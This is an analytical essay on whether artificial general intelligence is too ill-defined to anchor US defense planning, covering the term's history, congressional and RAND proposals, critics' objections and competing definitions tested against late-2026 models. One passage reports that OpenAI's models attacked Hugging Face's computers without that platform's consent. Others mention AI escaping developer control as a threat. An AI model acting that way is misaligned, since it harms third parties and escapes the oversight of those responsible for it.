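# Is AGI too ill-defined to anchor national security planning?

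## What is AGI, and how did it become a concept in defense planning?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical form of artificial intelligence that would match or exceed people across the vast majority of cognitive tasks. This is the common definition, according to *AGI*, a briefing from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Other definitions differ on which tasks count, which people the machine has to match, and what matching means. Several AI companies say they intend to build AGI.

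Since 2024 the term AGI has also appeared in advice to the US Congress, Senate testimony, and proposals for the Pentagon. Some defense planners and scholars object that it has no operational definition, meaning one that specifies what to measure to decide whether AGI is present. They would rather base threat assessments and budgets on specific AI capabilities, such as breaking into computer networks, helping someone make a biological weapon, or working for long stretches without supervision.

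### The basic terms

Narrow AI does one kind of job, so a chess program cannot read an X-ray. Pennachin and Goertzel, in *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, gave chess, medical diagnosis and driving as examples, and granted that some narrow programs do their job extremely well.

General-purpose AI is a single system that can do many jobs. The large language models behind chatbots are a familiar example. Developers train such a model to predict the next word in a text. The trained model can then translate, write computer code and summarize contracts, even though developers didn't build it separately for each job. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

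AGI would be a general-purpose system that performs at human level in nearly every field. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people in most or all fields.

Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, distinguishes a system's breadth from its level of ability. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. AGI requires a certain level of both breadth and ability, and superintelligence requires still greater ability. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many who now say "AGI" mean superintelligence. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from Marine Corps University Press, also treats the two words as synonyms. Planners need to distinguish them, because a machine as good as a competent staff officer calls for very different preparations than one that outthinks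 every general staff in the world.

In September 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, announced in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), that replaces "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (SI) in the language of executive agencies. The legal definition stays the same. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that SI covers whatever the US Code already calls AI, which is any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward objectives that people have set. That would include a spam filter. The single word "superintelligence", however, usually means a hypothetical machine that outdoes the best human minds. Politicians already mix the two meanings. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, used the abbreviation in the second sense when he said Congress would not use "SI"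 except for a model at or near "the high bar of super intelligence".

### Gubrud's definition of 1997

The phrase "artificial general intelligence" appears in a 1997 paper about war, *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud 1997), which Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, wrote for a nanotechnology conference. The paper was mostly about "assemblers", hypothetical machines that would build products molecule by molecule and could also copy themselves. If two hostile states both had assemblers, each generation of copying would double a state's capacity to make weapons, so a state that started one generation late would face roughly twice its own force. Gubrud concluded that both sides would feel pressure to start an arms buildup early, and to strike first once the arsenals had grown large and close together.

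Gubrud saw AI as a second source of the same danger. In his account, the need for human workers limited military production during the Cold War. Engineers and factory workers get tired, go home, make mistakes and sometimes refuse to take part. A machine that could replace the human brain in general would remove that limit. New copies would not need twenty years of schooling, and a state could end up with an arms industry and a military that run themselves and obey orders "without delay or resistance".

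Gubrud's definition follows from that worry. It requires that the systems "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that they be able to acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and that they be "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. The examples include managing a mine, flying an aircraft, analyzing intelligence and planning a battle. Gubrud added that the systems need not be conscious or have any other faculty that the job does not require.

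The idea that defense planning adopted was therefore already partly military. The third condition concerns replacing people in military work, which a planner can at least picture, but it is too vague to serve as a test. "Essentially any phase" leaves unclear how many phases are required, how well the machine has to perform in each, and who decides. The first condition concerns the machinery rather than what it can do. Gubrud also doubted that there would be a clear moment of arrival, and predicted that real AI systems would probably resemble human minds only roughly and develop through "varied and unexpected forms, bypassing human equivalence."

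### The revival in the 2000s

Few people noticed Gubrud's paper, and the term was later coined again independently. Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that in about 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI and could not settle on a title. "Real AI" seemed too provocative. Goertzel asked friends for ideas, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later.

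Pennachin and Goertzel used the term for a different purpose, to distinguish their kind of research from narrow AI, which by then made up the vast bulk of the field. They wrote that general intelligence had been AI's original goal, that most researchers had dropped it because it was hard, and that working on it had come to be seen as a bit like building a perpetual motion machine. Their description of the goal is looser than Gubrud's, and in places more demanding. They describe software that solves complex problems in many domains and controls itself autonomously, with its own "thoughts, worries, feelings". Their description leaves out the military operations in Gubrud's and restores the inner life he had dismissed.

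The people who spread the term knew it was imprecise. Goertzel has complained about all three words in it, noting that no real system will ever be totally general and that nobody is quite sure what intelligence is. In their introduction to a later volume on AGI, Wang and Goertzel wrote that its precise definition is part of what the field studies. That is reasonable for researchers, who often start with a rough name for something and refine its meaning as they learn. A government that wants to base spending or military orders on the term has a harder problem, because it has to act before researchers have settled on a definition.

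### How the term reached Washington

The most prominent early call for a national AGI program came in November 2024 from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to report on the security implications of trade with China. All 12 members voted to approve the commission's *2024 Report to Congress*, which lists ten of its 32 recommendations as most important. The first of those ten is that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" an AGI capability. The Manhattan Project was the secret American program that built the atomic bomb during the Second World War.

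Congress would give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies, and would fund those contracts. The Secretary of Defense would give items in the AI supply chain a "DX" rating, which moves an order to the front of the queue at American suppliers.

The commission wrote that AGI generally means systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" that "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task." The two halves of this definition set different standards. A system that equals human experts in every field but beats none of them meets the first and fails the second, which is much closer to what most writers call superintelligence. A program based on this definition could therefore reach its goal by the first standard and still be years short of the second, and the recommendation gives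 no way to choose between them.

The gap matters more because the commission framed the effort as a race. Michael Kuiken, one of its members, told Axios (2025) that AGI "seems to be the direction that everyone is headed" and that it was critical for the United States to be the first mover. A country trying to reach AGI first needs a fairly firm idea of what counts as reaching it.

In March 2025, Jim Mitre, a researcher at RAND, a nonprofit research organization that does extensive work on defense, testified before a Senate Armed Services subcommittee. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) described AGI as human-level or superhuman intelligence "across a wide variety of cognitive tasks", a far lower bar than the commission's "every task". He set out five problems AGI might pose, from sudden "wonder weapons" to instability between rival states.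 He also asked the senators what the government would do if an AI lab announced a model that could supply the equivalent of a million computer programmers, each as able as the top 1 percent of human programmers.

That September, RAND and Perry World House, a research center at the University of Pennsylvania, published a set of papers titled *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). The collection did not ask contributors to use a particular definition of AGI, but it reports that most of their definitions shared a core: the system performs valuable or important tasks at or above human level, over a general range, with some autonomy. The disagreements begin over which tasks count as valuable, how general the range must be, and how much autonomy is enough.

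By then the term was entering defense legislation. The defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 created a Pentagon steering committee on the future of AI. Its tasks include analyzing technologies that could lead to AGI, according to DefenseScoop (2025), which used a definition from IBM to explain the term. In June 2026 an amendment proposed through the House Rules Committee (2026) would have added an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" at the Pentagon.

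### What a plan needs from its central concept

A planning anchor is the concept on which a plan's forecasts, warning signs, triggers and budgets depend. For example, suppose a rival state is developing a ballistic missile that can carry a nuclear warhead 6,000 kilometers, far enough to hit a country its missiles could not reach before. Planners in that country need the concept of "a missile with that range" for five purposes.

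1. It has to support a forecast. Analysts can study the rival's engines, fuel and earlier rockets and estimate when the missile will be ready. They may disagree about the year, but they are all dating the same event.
2. It has to come with a warning sign, something visible before the danger is complete. Here that would be a test of a larger engine, or a flight that falls short of the full distance.
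3. It has to supply a trigger for action. Leaders can agree in advance that a successful flight beyond a stated distance will lead them to disperse their bombers or deploy interceptors.
4. It has to justify a budget line. Someone must be able to say what the money buys (so many radars, so many interceptors) and why that purchase answers that missile.
5. It has to let people tell success from failure afterwards. Either the interceptors can hit a missile of that type in a test or they can't.

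In practice, a missile's range is harder to determine, because it depends on the weight of the warhead and states conceal their tests. A measure can still anchor planning despite a good deal of this kind of uncertainty, because an analyst who estimates 5,500 kilometers and one who estimates 6,000 disagree about a single quantity, and the next test flight may settle the disagreement.

Planners can also combine a missile's range with geography to judge what is at stake, as in a historical case from Gubrud's paper. Once intercontinental missiles existed, American planners had to assume that a war would open with strikes on their air and missile bases, with only minutes of warning. Intermediate-range missiles would have been a lesser threat to the United States from Soviet soil, but in Cuba they were close enough to be a serious one, and in 1962 Washington confronted Moscow directly to get them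 removed.

With AGI in place of the missile, the commission's proposal works reasonably well for budgeting, at least in that Congress could sign the contracts and set the priority rating without settling what AGI is. It works badly for telling success from failure, for the reason already given. Mitre's question about a million programmers is much closer to a trigger because it specifies a skill, a standard and a quantity, and it would work just as well without the word "AGI".

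The central question is whether anyone can define AGI precisely enough for all five jobs. If nobody can, planners need to know whether a list of specific capabilities would work better and what it would leave out.

### Unclear is different from far off

Skeptics of AGI often argue both that nobody knows what it means and that it isn't coming soon. Evidence for one claim is not evidence for the other. For example, a missile that could hit any city on Earth within five minutes of launch is a clear idea, but no state is close to having one. A planner could watch for such a missile and sensibly spend very little on it.

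A term can also stay unclear when the machines it might describe are already in use. In September 2026, OpenAI said that AGI might have arrived, or be imminent, with its new model Astra. Musser found that by some older definitions AGI had arrived years before, and that by others current systems still lacked essential faculties. Agüera y Arcas dates AGI to the first models with a command of language. Joscha Bach, another long-standing AGI researcher, denies that today's models qualify because he thinks a truly intelligent system should learn far more from far less text. The two disagree about what the term should require, so faster progress would not settle their dispute.

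The pace of AI progress has no bearing on the objection that AGI is ill-defined. The usual argument for planning doesn't answer that objection either. Mitre told the senators that the timing of AGI is uncertain, but that its emergence is plausible and the consequences grave enough to plan for. That is a good reply to someone who thinks AGI is decades away, but a planner still needs to know what counts as AGI to decide which lab's announcement should set the plan in motion.

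## Why do critics say AGI cannot anchor a plan?

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn make the objection in *The Cost of the AGI Delusion*, a 2025 *Foreign Affairs* article. Horowitz directs Perry World House, and his official Pentagon biography lists him as a former deputy assistant secretary of defense for force development and emerging capabilities.

Horowitz and Kahn argue that AI researchers can't agree on how to define AGI, so "no one agrees on where the finish line is", and any policy of racing toward it is dubious from the start. They are responding to the belief, which had taken hold in Washington, that AGI will improve itself, surpass human ability, and give whoever builds it first a lead that nobody else can close. They point out that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called AGI "not a useful concept" in August 2025, a month after comparing his company's work to the Manhattan Project.

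Critics also listed weaknesses of the models of 2025, including shallow reasoning and poor long-term memory. That list is now out of date. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The objection that AGI has no agreed threshold still holds, because models can get much better at mathematics without anyone agreeing on what counts as AGI.

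In *AGI Is Not a Milestone* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists affiliated with Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, make a different argument against the same belief. They grant that AGI has no agreed definition but think this "misses the point". If AGI were as momentous as people claim, they suggest, it should be obvious when someone has built it. The atomic bomb was a good milestone for the Manhattan Project because nobody could miss the explosion and because the bomb changed world politics almost at once. Narayanan and Kapoor expect neither to be true of AGI. They argue that a company's announcement that it had built AGI would give policymakers no reason to act differently.

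In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (2025), Jon Lindsay, who teaches cybersecurity and international affairs at Georgia Tech, finds definitions of AGI "all over the map", from human-level intelligence to a new form of life. He blames incentives, because AI companies, defense contractors and Pentagon buying offices all gain when people fear that China or Russia will reach superintelligence first. His main example is a book on AI by Henry Kissinger, Eric Schmidt and others, in which he finds pairs of claims that seem to contradict each other. In one pair, leaders will be unable to trust their most solid intelligence, yet machines will kill with very little uncertainty. In another, AI will be a key source of order in the world, yet it will destabilize everyone. In logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so Lindsay concludes that stories about AGI can support any conclusion the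 teller wants.

The claims Lindsay cites prove less than intended. The claims about trust and killing can both be true, because a missile can hit a building precisely even when the intelligence about who is inside is wrong. All of these claims also concern what AI will do, so a sharper definition of AGI would not change them. The point about incentives is better, but it is a reason to distrust some of the people who use the term, who could be self-interested and still mean something definite by it.

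Other officials have come close to this position. Schmidt, who chaired the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, later wrote an op-ed with Selina Xu urging people to stop obsessing over AGI, as Henry Farrell notes in *The twilight of tech unilateralism*. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Colin Kahl of Stanford and Jim Mitre of RAND reject the idea that the race has a single finish line, but they still use the term AGI.

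Emil Michael, the Pentagon's current chief technology officer, dismisses AI fears for a different reason. In September 2026 a former Anthropic engineer, Jacob Coxon, warned that superhuman systems would soon be able to "hack anything". Michael replied that it is easy to get caught in a "doom loop", and that the free market, cooperation within the industry and engagement with government could limit the harm, according to Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026). His disagreement is about how dangerous AI is, and someone could share his view while thinking AGI is well defined.

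### The argument in steps

No single critic sets out the whole case. Assembled from their essays, it runs roughly like this:

1. Planners need a central concept that can do the five jobs of a planning anchor, from forecasting to checking success.
2. People who use the term "AGI" do not agree on what would count as reaching it.
3. No observable event would mark its arrival, so planners cannot use its arrival as a trigger or watch for signs of it.
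4. A state's power depends on its resources and on how widely it adopts AI, as well as on how capable its best model is. Even a confirmed AGI would not show planners how far the balance had shifted.
5. The term lumps together threats that belong to different agencies and need different responses.
6. Planners should therefore drop AGI as an anchor and build on specific capabilities.

The conclusion also depends on the claim that a list of specific capabilities would do the five jobs better, which the critics do not show and mostly do not try to show. Horowitz and Kahn would rather Washington train public employees to use AI, modernize the government's computing and data, and spend billions on buying AI systems, especially for the Pentagon. Narayanan and Kapoor want policymakers to help existing AI spread safely through the economy. Someone who accepted all of their criticism would still not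 have a list of capabilities to watch.

### No agreed finish line

Horowitz said in an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, that people could still be arguing fifteen years from now about whether AGI has arrived. He observed that once AI can do something, people call it programming, so AGI always seems to be still in the future.

A government can plan around a definition of AGI before experts agree on one. Economists still dispute what income is, but tax offices collect money every year using a definition that legislators chose. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, did something similar in an August 2026 report, which first defined AGI and then examined how the United States or China might gain or lose power as it develops. Even Lindsay relies on a definition when he puts the chance of AGI by 2027, 2030 or 2041 at about zero. He takes AGI to mean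 a single system that exceeds human cognitive abilities in all areas. He can fairly answer that the most dramatic predictions depend on such a system, but planners can also choose a definition to work with.

Choosing a definition works best for someone who also controls what follows from it. Congress can decide what a contractor must deliver before it gets paid, but not what a Chinese laboratory is trying to build or which American achievement would frighten Beijing. If the United States adopted a definition and China's developers were aiming at something else, America could come first in reaching a goal that nobody else was pursuing. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, deny that the competition is a race. *Rethinking the Global AI Race* (2025), an article published by the same think tank, similarly argues that building a nuclear weapon and landing on the moon were projects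 with a clear end, unlike AI.

This argument is therefore strongest against plans to reach AGI first, such as the US-China commission's proposal for a new Manhattan Project. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can know how much more to spend on such a program without being able to tell when it has reached its goal.

Plans for coping with AGI are less vulnerable to disputes over its definition. A hospital can stock masks and train staff for a pandemic without settling how many countries must have cases before an outbreak counts as one. It would also be odd to hold AGI to a standard that the rest of the field fails. In *The lack of a shared lexicon is undermining responsible AI-military integration*, Warner and Romansky (2026) complain that the services, the agencies and the world at large have no common way to talk about military AI of any kind, and they propose agreeing on a vocabulary.

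Horowitz has not dropped the subject despite the confusion over what AGI means. He and Mitre were among the series editors of the 2025 papers on the AGI race by Kreps and colleagues.

### No event to watch for

Narayanan and Kapoor's deeper claim is that choosing a definition wouldn't help, because every kind of definition fails when someone tries to use it.

Some definitions of AGI are based on AI's effects. In 2018 OpenAI defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work." Narayanan and Kapoor agree that this would matter enormously, but they say the definition describes the state of the world rather than a machine. Whether AI can outperform a medical researcher, for instance, depends partly on whether society lets AI run large experiments on people, and no laboratory test can determine that. By the time anyone could confirm that AGI had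 arrived in this sense, the economy would already have changed.

Other definitions depend on things researchers have great difficulty observing inside a system, such as whether it truly understands causes or learns the way people do. Most definitions therefore rely on behavior, usually test scores, and developers respond by building systems that do well on the tests but may not be much use outside them.

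Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate the problem with a hypothetical model, a far more competent version of o3 built the same way. OpenAI released o3 in 2025, and it could search the web and run code as part of its reasoning. When asked to play chess, the hypothetical model downloads a chess program and plays at a superhuman level. It also beats people at many other tasks, so it arguably meets some definitions of AGI, but it cannot learn a new skill from experience unless its developers retrain it. Two experts could agree on every fact about this system and still disagree about whether it was AGI. The real o3 prompted a similar disagreement. The economist Tyler Cowen thought it was AGI, Ethan Mollick called it a "jagged AGI" (very strong in some areas and weak in others), and other people saw only a marginal improvement. When OpenAI said in September 2026 that AGI might have arrived with Astra,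 a planner whose orders depended on AGI's arrival would have had to choose between conflicting judgments like these.

Horowitz applies the same doubt to some strategists' worry that a state about to lose the AGI race would attack its rival's laboratories. He told ChinaTalk that such an attack makes sense only if AGI arrives all at once, coming second is worthless, and the attacker can see the rival's progress clearly enough to know what to hit and when. He doubts all three conditions, and thinks a leader who was even slightly unsure of them would rather try to catch up than start a war with a nuclear power.

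Planners can respond to the critics by watching for something other than AGI, such as Mitre's million expert programmers. This is a good response, but planners who give it concede much of the critics' point, because the trigger would then be the programmers rather than AGI.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will soon set off recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI builds a better one at increasing speed. They admit that they could be wrong and that the effects might then be sudden, so they want early warning systems. They add that definitions of AGI do not capture this danger, because a system could qualify as AGI without being close to improving itself, or be close without qualifying.

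Still, these critics go too far in saying that a company's announcement of AGI would have no implications for policymakers. Even weak evidence can justify a closer look. If a smoke alarm sometimes goes off because of burnt toast, it makes sense to check the kitchen before evacuating the building. Similarly, a defense ministry could treat a claim of AGI as grounds for asking to test the model.

### Power depends on more than capability

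The critics rely heavily on the history of technology. Horowitz and Kahn recall that Benjamin Franklin showed in 1752 that lightning was electricity and that Nikola Tesla developed alternating current in the late 1880s, yet most homes did not have a power outlet until many years later. A German engineer invented the modern combustion engine in 1876, but the most prominent early leader in cars was an American company, Ford, which got ahead through better production rather than better engines. AI adoption is also slow. They write that, by some estimates, more than 80 percent of AI projects fail to deliver results.

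Horowitz particularly worries that American companies will make the breakthroughs, but old budgeting systems and bureaucracy will keep the government from using them. He expects that China could make the same breakthroughs later and adopt them faster. The Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) suggests that China may already be years ahead in putting AI to work.

Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability, which is how well a system solves the tasks people set it, from power, which is its ability to change the world and depends on what people connect it to. A model that could run a bank's computers flawlessly has no power over the bank until someone gives it access. They think discussions of AGI confuse the two, and so make it seem that humans automatically lose control once AI reaches a certain level of capability. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the longer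 paper behind their essay, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without being like a separate species.

Most of this criticism rests on a forecast rather than on the definition of AGI. The critics expect the benefits of AI to come slowly, so they think being first matters less than the racers believe. Even if everyone agreed tomorrow on an exact test for AGI and a Chinese laboratory passed it next week, American planners would still have to work out how soon China's army could make use of it. Likewise, the difficulty with engines in 1876 was not how to define them. The critics' forecast could also turn out wrong even if the definition of AGI stayed as muddled as it is now.

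Part of the argument does concern definition. People care about AGI because of its expected effects, but developers can only test the system itself. Planners could test for AGI if it were defined by a system's properties, but they would learn little about the consequences, and waiting for the consequences themselves would leave them no time to prepare. Any planning anchor that relies on a laboratory test, even for a specific capability such as hacking, has this gap between test results and real effects. The gap is narrower for hacking, though, because breaking into a test network is fairly close to breaking into a real one.

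As a forecast about war, the claim of slow adoption is also on weaker ground. Narayanan and Kapoor say in a footnote that they do not analyze military AI, so their decades of gradual spread through the economy are not an estimate for armed forces. Armies under fire can change quickly. Shashank Joshi, defense editor of *The Economist*, told ChinaTalk about Ukrainian pilots who fly small attack drones by video link. An average pilot, he said, hits the target perhaps 15 to 20 percent of the time, partly because jamming cuts the signal near the end. Software that guides the drone over the last stretch, from 100 meters up to about 2 kilometers, raises the rate above 80 percent, and pilots need about half an hour of training to use it. Ukraine still had to adopt the software, as Horowitz would insist. But nobody had to wait for a generation of workers to retrain. (The software is also about as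 narrow as AI gets, so the example does nothing for AGI as a concept.)

AI systems can harm people who have not adopted them. In July 2026 OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues (2026), in *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change*, call the attack the most notable of the incidents behind that autumn's warnings, which they consider overblown. They may be right about the warnings, but the attack counts against the version of the distinction between capability and power in which people decide how much power a system gets. Hugging Face did not decide to give OpenAI's models access to its computers. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that OpenAI should have contained its models better, and that containment is the kind of design choice they have in mind. A planner would still want to know how capable a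 model has to be before such choices start to fail, so capability would still matter to the plan.

### One word for several threats

The critics imply this last argument more often than they state it. Horowitz told ChinaTalk that AI is "a general purpose technology, not a specific widget", so anyone looking for the AI version of the nuclear bomb or the stealth bomber is missing the point. He argued more directly against bundling different capabilities under one word when he complained that people now say "drone" for cruise missiles, munitions that circle until they find a target, surveillance aircraft, and uncrewed aircraft that launch their own weapons. He said it would help to use the correct name for each because they are different capabilities.

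AGI covers an even wider range of threats. People who fear it may have in mind a new biological weapon, a crippled power grid, software that escapes its developers' control, or a rival whose economy pulls far ahead. Health agencies and companies that sell synthetic DNA can help guard against biological weapons, but protecting the power grid takes utilities and network defenders. Neither group can do much about a rival's economic growth. An official who asks for money "to prepare for AGI" has not specified which of these groups would get it.

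Kahl and Mitre similarly divide the competition with China into at least five races, including one to innovate, one to bring AI into national security organizations, and one to bring it into the economy while managing the disruption. A country could lead in one race and trail badly in another, and a single score for progress toward AGI would hide this.

Lindsay adds dangers that planners in an AGI program might not look for, because they come from the people using AI. These dangers don't require a machine smarter than any human. Commanders may overrate their automated weapons and end up in long wars that the weapons fail to win. Officers who depend on AI may lose the habit of reading and thinking for themselves. Disappointed investors could set off a financial crisis.

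But governments often use broad headings and divide the work underneath them. "Weapons of mass destruction" covers nuclear, chemical and biological arms, and separate treaties and specialists deal with each. Mitre did the same in his Senate testimony, splitting AGI into five problems. Bundling these problems would be a serious fault in a single budget line or trigger marked "AGI", but not in a heading with separate plans beneath it, provided that someone actually writes those plans. The heading could even be useful if one new model brought several of these threats at once, since each agency alone would see only part of what was happening.

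### Does vagueness defeat planning, or only a trigger?

AGI is ill-defined in two ways. People use the term for different things, as the US-China commission and Mitre do, and even people who share one meaning can't always say whether a system qualifies. An agency can fix the first problem in its own documents by stating which meaning it intends. The second remains, but planners already use other concepts with blurred boundaries. Hunger shades gradually into famine, for example, yet food security experts classify famines by setting thresholds for food shortage, child malnutrition and deaths. These thresholds are partly arbitrary, but they work because people can measure all three and broadly agree that they are the right things to measure. There is no such agreement yet on what to measure for AGI, so an order to act "when AGI arrives" is a bad order.

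Much planning involves no such order. After Horowitz played down the risk of a surprise attack over AGI, ChinaTalk's host, Jordan Schneider, suggested that a worried state might turn to sabotage and assassination instead, as in the long shadow conflict between Israel and Iran. Horowitz replied that every AI company is probably already under daily attack from hackers, some of them possibly backed by states. If he is right, governments have reason to help protect AI laboratories now and would gain nothing by first deciding whether the laboratories' models are AGI.

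RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* defends planning for AGI much as Mitre did in the Senate, and it too leaves unclear what officials should plan for. It compares AI to earlier shocks, including the Arab uprisings and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, when policymakers could see many of the underlying forces at work but mostly failed to plan for the hardest cases. The warning about complacency is fair, but even an official who thought an invasion of Ukraine unlikely knew it would mean Russian troops crossing the border in force. RAND's advice becomes usable once someone replaces "AGI" with a description of the hard case, such as a rival that can suddenly find flaws in most of the software a military runs on.

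Horowitz and Kahn say officials need not stop thinking about AGI. They point out that some policies they favor anyway, such as supporting research, domestic chipmaking and the power supply, would also bring more advanced AI sooner. But they oppose pursuing AGI at the expense of using the AI that already exists.

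## How far apart are the definitions, and can AGI be measured?

Rival definitions of AGI describe different machines, which makes the missing finish line matter much more. The differences are easiest to see by comparing what an observer would have to check under each definition.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." To tell whether an AI system meets that definition, an observer would have to list the things people do for pay, compare its performance with people's on each of them, and decide whether "most" means most jobs, most hours or most wages.

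Google DeepMind, Google's main AI lab, has described AGI as AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, collected this and several other definitions in a 2026 essay. To test a machine against DeepMind's definition, an observer would give it and people the same mental tasks and compare the results. These would include tasks that hardly anyone is paid to do, such as following the plot of a film.

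François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, defines AGI as a system that can "efficiently acquire new skills outside of its training data". A high score on a familiar task proves little by this standard, because the system may have seen thousands of similar tasks in training. A tester would need tasks that are new to the system and a record of how much practice it took to master them.

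Shane Legg, the DeepMind co-founder who suggested the term to Goertzel, now uses a scale. "Minimal AGI" is an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do, and "full AGI" covers the whole range of human thought, including new scientific theories and symphonies. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* describes his proposed test. The system must first pass a broad set of typical human tasks. Teams of people then get full access to its workings and spend months looking for a weak point. The system qualifies only if they find none.

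DeepMind's founder, Demis Hassabis, sets an even higher bar, requiring AGI to have all the cognitive capabilities humans have. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, reports that he has proposed an "Einstein Test", which would check whether a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 could work out general relativity. A machine could match people at most cognitive tasks and still be far from passing this test, so even colleagues at one company could disagree about whether they had built AGI.

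Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, compares three of the best-known attempts to measure AGI and concludes that they are "three quantities" rather than three estimates of the same one. More precise measurement wouldn't make them agree, just as a better ruler wouldn't reconcile one person's measurement of a child's height with another's measurement of the child's weight. Even a plain phrase like "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves open which humans, which tasks, and how much time and help each side gets.

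### Why the term worked until AI got close

Toner thinks AGI was once a usable term. She calls it a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas with no single agreed meaning. In the early 2000s, AI systems filtered spam and read zip codes, and every definition of AGI lay far beyond them, so people who heard the term would still think in roughly the right direction. Similarly, someone leaving Chicago can say "I'm driving to New York" without specifying the city or the state, but has to choose after crossing the state line.

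The differences between definitions matter because AI capabilities are jagged, meaning that a system can be very strong at some tasks and weak at others that people find similar or easier. It can therefore meet one definition years before another. The differences might never have mattered if AI had improved smoothly, from the level of a mouse to a chimpanzee to a person, because it could then have met all the definitions at about the same time. Toner notes that serious people announced the arrival of AGI in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others still thought it was at least a decade away. She thinks the word stopped being useful as early as 2022, when the first ChatGPT was clearly general but also below human level in most ways.

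What she would say in its place depends on what the speaker is trying to predict. People who expect the world to change sharply once AI reaches some point should name the point and explain why it matters. She suggests four:

- fully automated AI research and development, which could set off recursive self-improvement
- AI as adaptable as humans, which could cause massive job losses that never reverse
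- self-sufficient AI, which would no longer need people to supply its energy or chips and could do without them
- AI that is conscious or otherwise deserves moral consideration, which should change how people treat it

People who only want to say that AI still has a long way to go can use the word "superintelligence", which Toner thinks is still far enough off to be useful as a direction. But the word is now ambiguous in Washington, because executive agencies have to call every AI system "Super Intelligence".

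Toner's account of how the term broke down is convincing, but some of her milestones would be more useful to a planner than others. An inspector with access to a laboratory could check whether people still choose the experiments and write the code. Self-sufficiency is also partly observable, since people can see who runs the power stations and repairs the chip factories. However, "as adaptable as humans" has the same difficulties as Chollet's definition, and there is no accepted test for consciousness. Toner's list omits biological weapons and attacks on computer networks because she was looking for changes that would transform the world, but defense planners also have to prepare for disasters that wouldn't.

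### Four definitions applied to the models of late 2026

The abilities of the best models of late 2026 are uneven enough to show the problem. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) lists among their strengths a gold-medal performance at the world finals of a major programming contest and AI-assisted progress on the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids. Claude's part in proving the Riemann hypothesis is another example.

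In November 2026, Google researchers published their own test, which covers the weak side. It has 544 questions that most people can answer without special knowledge. In one, the test-taker sees a picture of coffee mugs and has to count those in front that have no steam rising from them. In another, they have to name the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in groups of four, each with an original and three close variants.

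The five best of the 18 models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right across repeated tries and variants, their average fell to 85.8 percent. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra led with 92.4 percent (Faisal 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). Some of the drop would occur even if mistakes fell at random, since a model that gets each of four questions right 97 percent of the time will get all four right only about 89 percent of the time. The test also overstates how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because the researchers kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong in four tries.

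Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and other tests from the same month also found visual weaknesses. *HumanSightBench* (2026) reports consistent weaknesses on visual questions that people find easy. *TuringSpace* (2026) tested models on interactive versions of the puzzles websites use to tell people from bots. GPT-6 Astra failed 97 of 375 attempts and Google's Gemini 4 Argon failed 153. The models' clicks landed on their intended targets, but the models often misread the picture, especially by misjudging depth.

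But "weak at vision" is too simple. In *FlowBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra was more accurate than people in every category of spatial question about real scenes, while people did better on simulated ones. (The people and the models answered different subsets of the questions, so the comparison is rough.)

Four observers could accept all of this evidence and still reach different verdicts.

The observer using OpenAI's definition can't yet say whether AI meets it. Proving theorems and writing software are valuable, but the definition requires outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, and test scores don't show how much of that work AI could take over. Even a user's experience is hard to interpret. Goertzel told Musser that Astra does only what he could do himself, but faster, which an employer might well count as outperforming him.

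The observer using Google DeepMind's phrase could reasonably say yes, because AI performs at or above human level on a great many cognitive tasks, and "most" allows for failures such as miscounting mugs. That answer is still arguable. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Benjamin Todd finds current models "impressively general, but not yet AGI".

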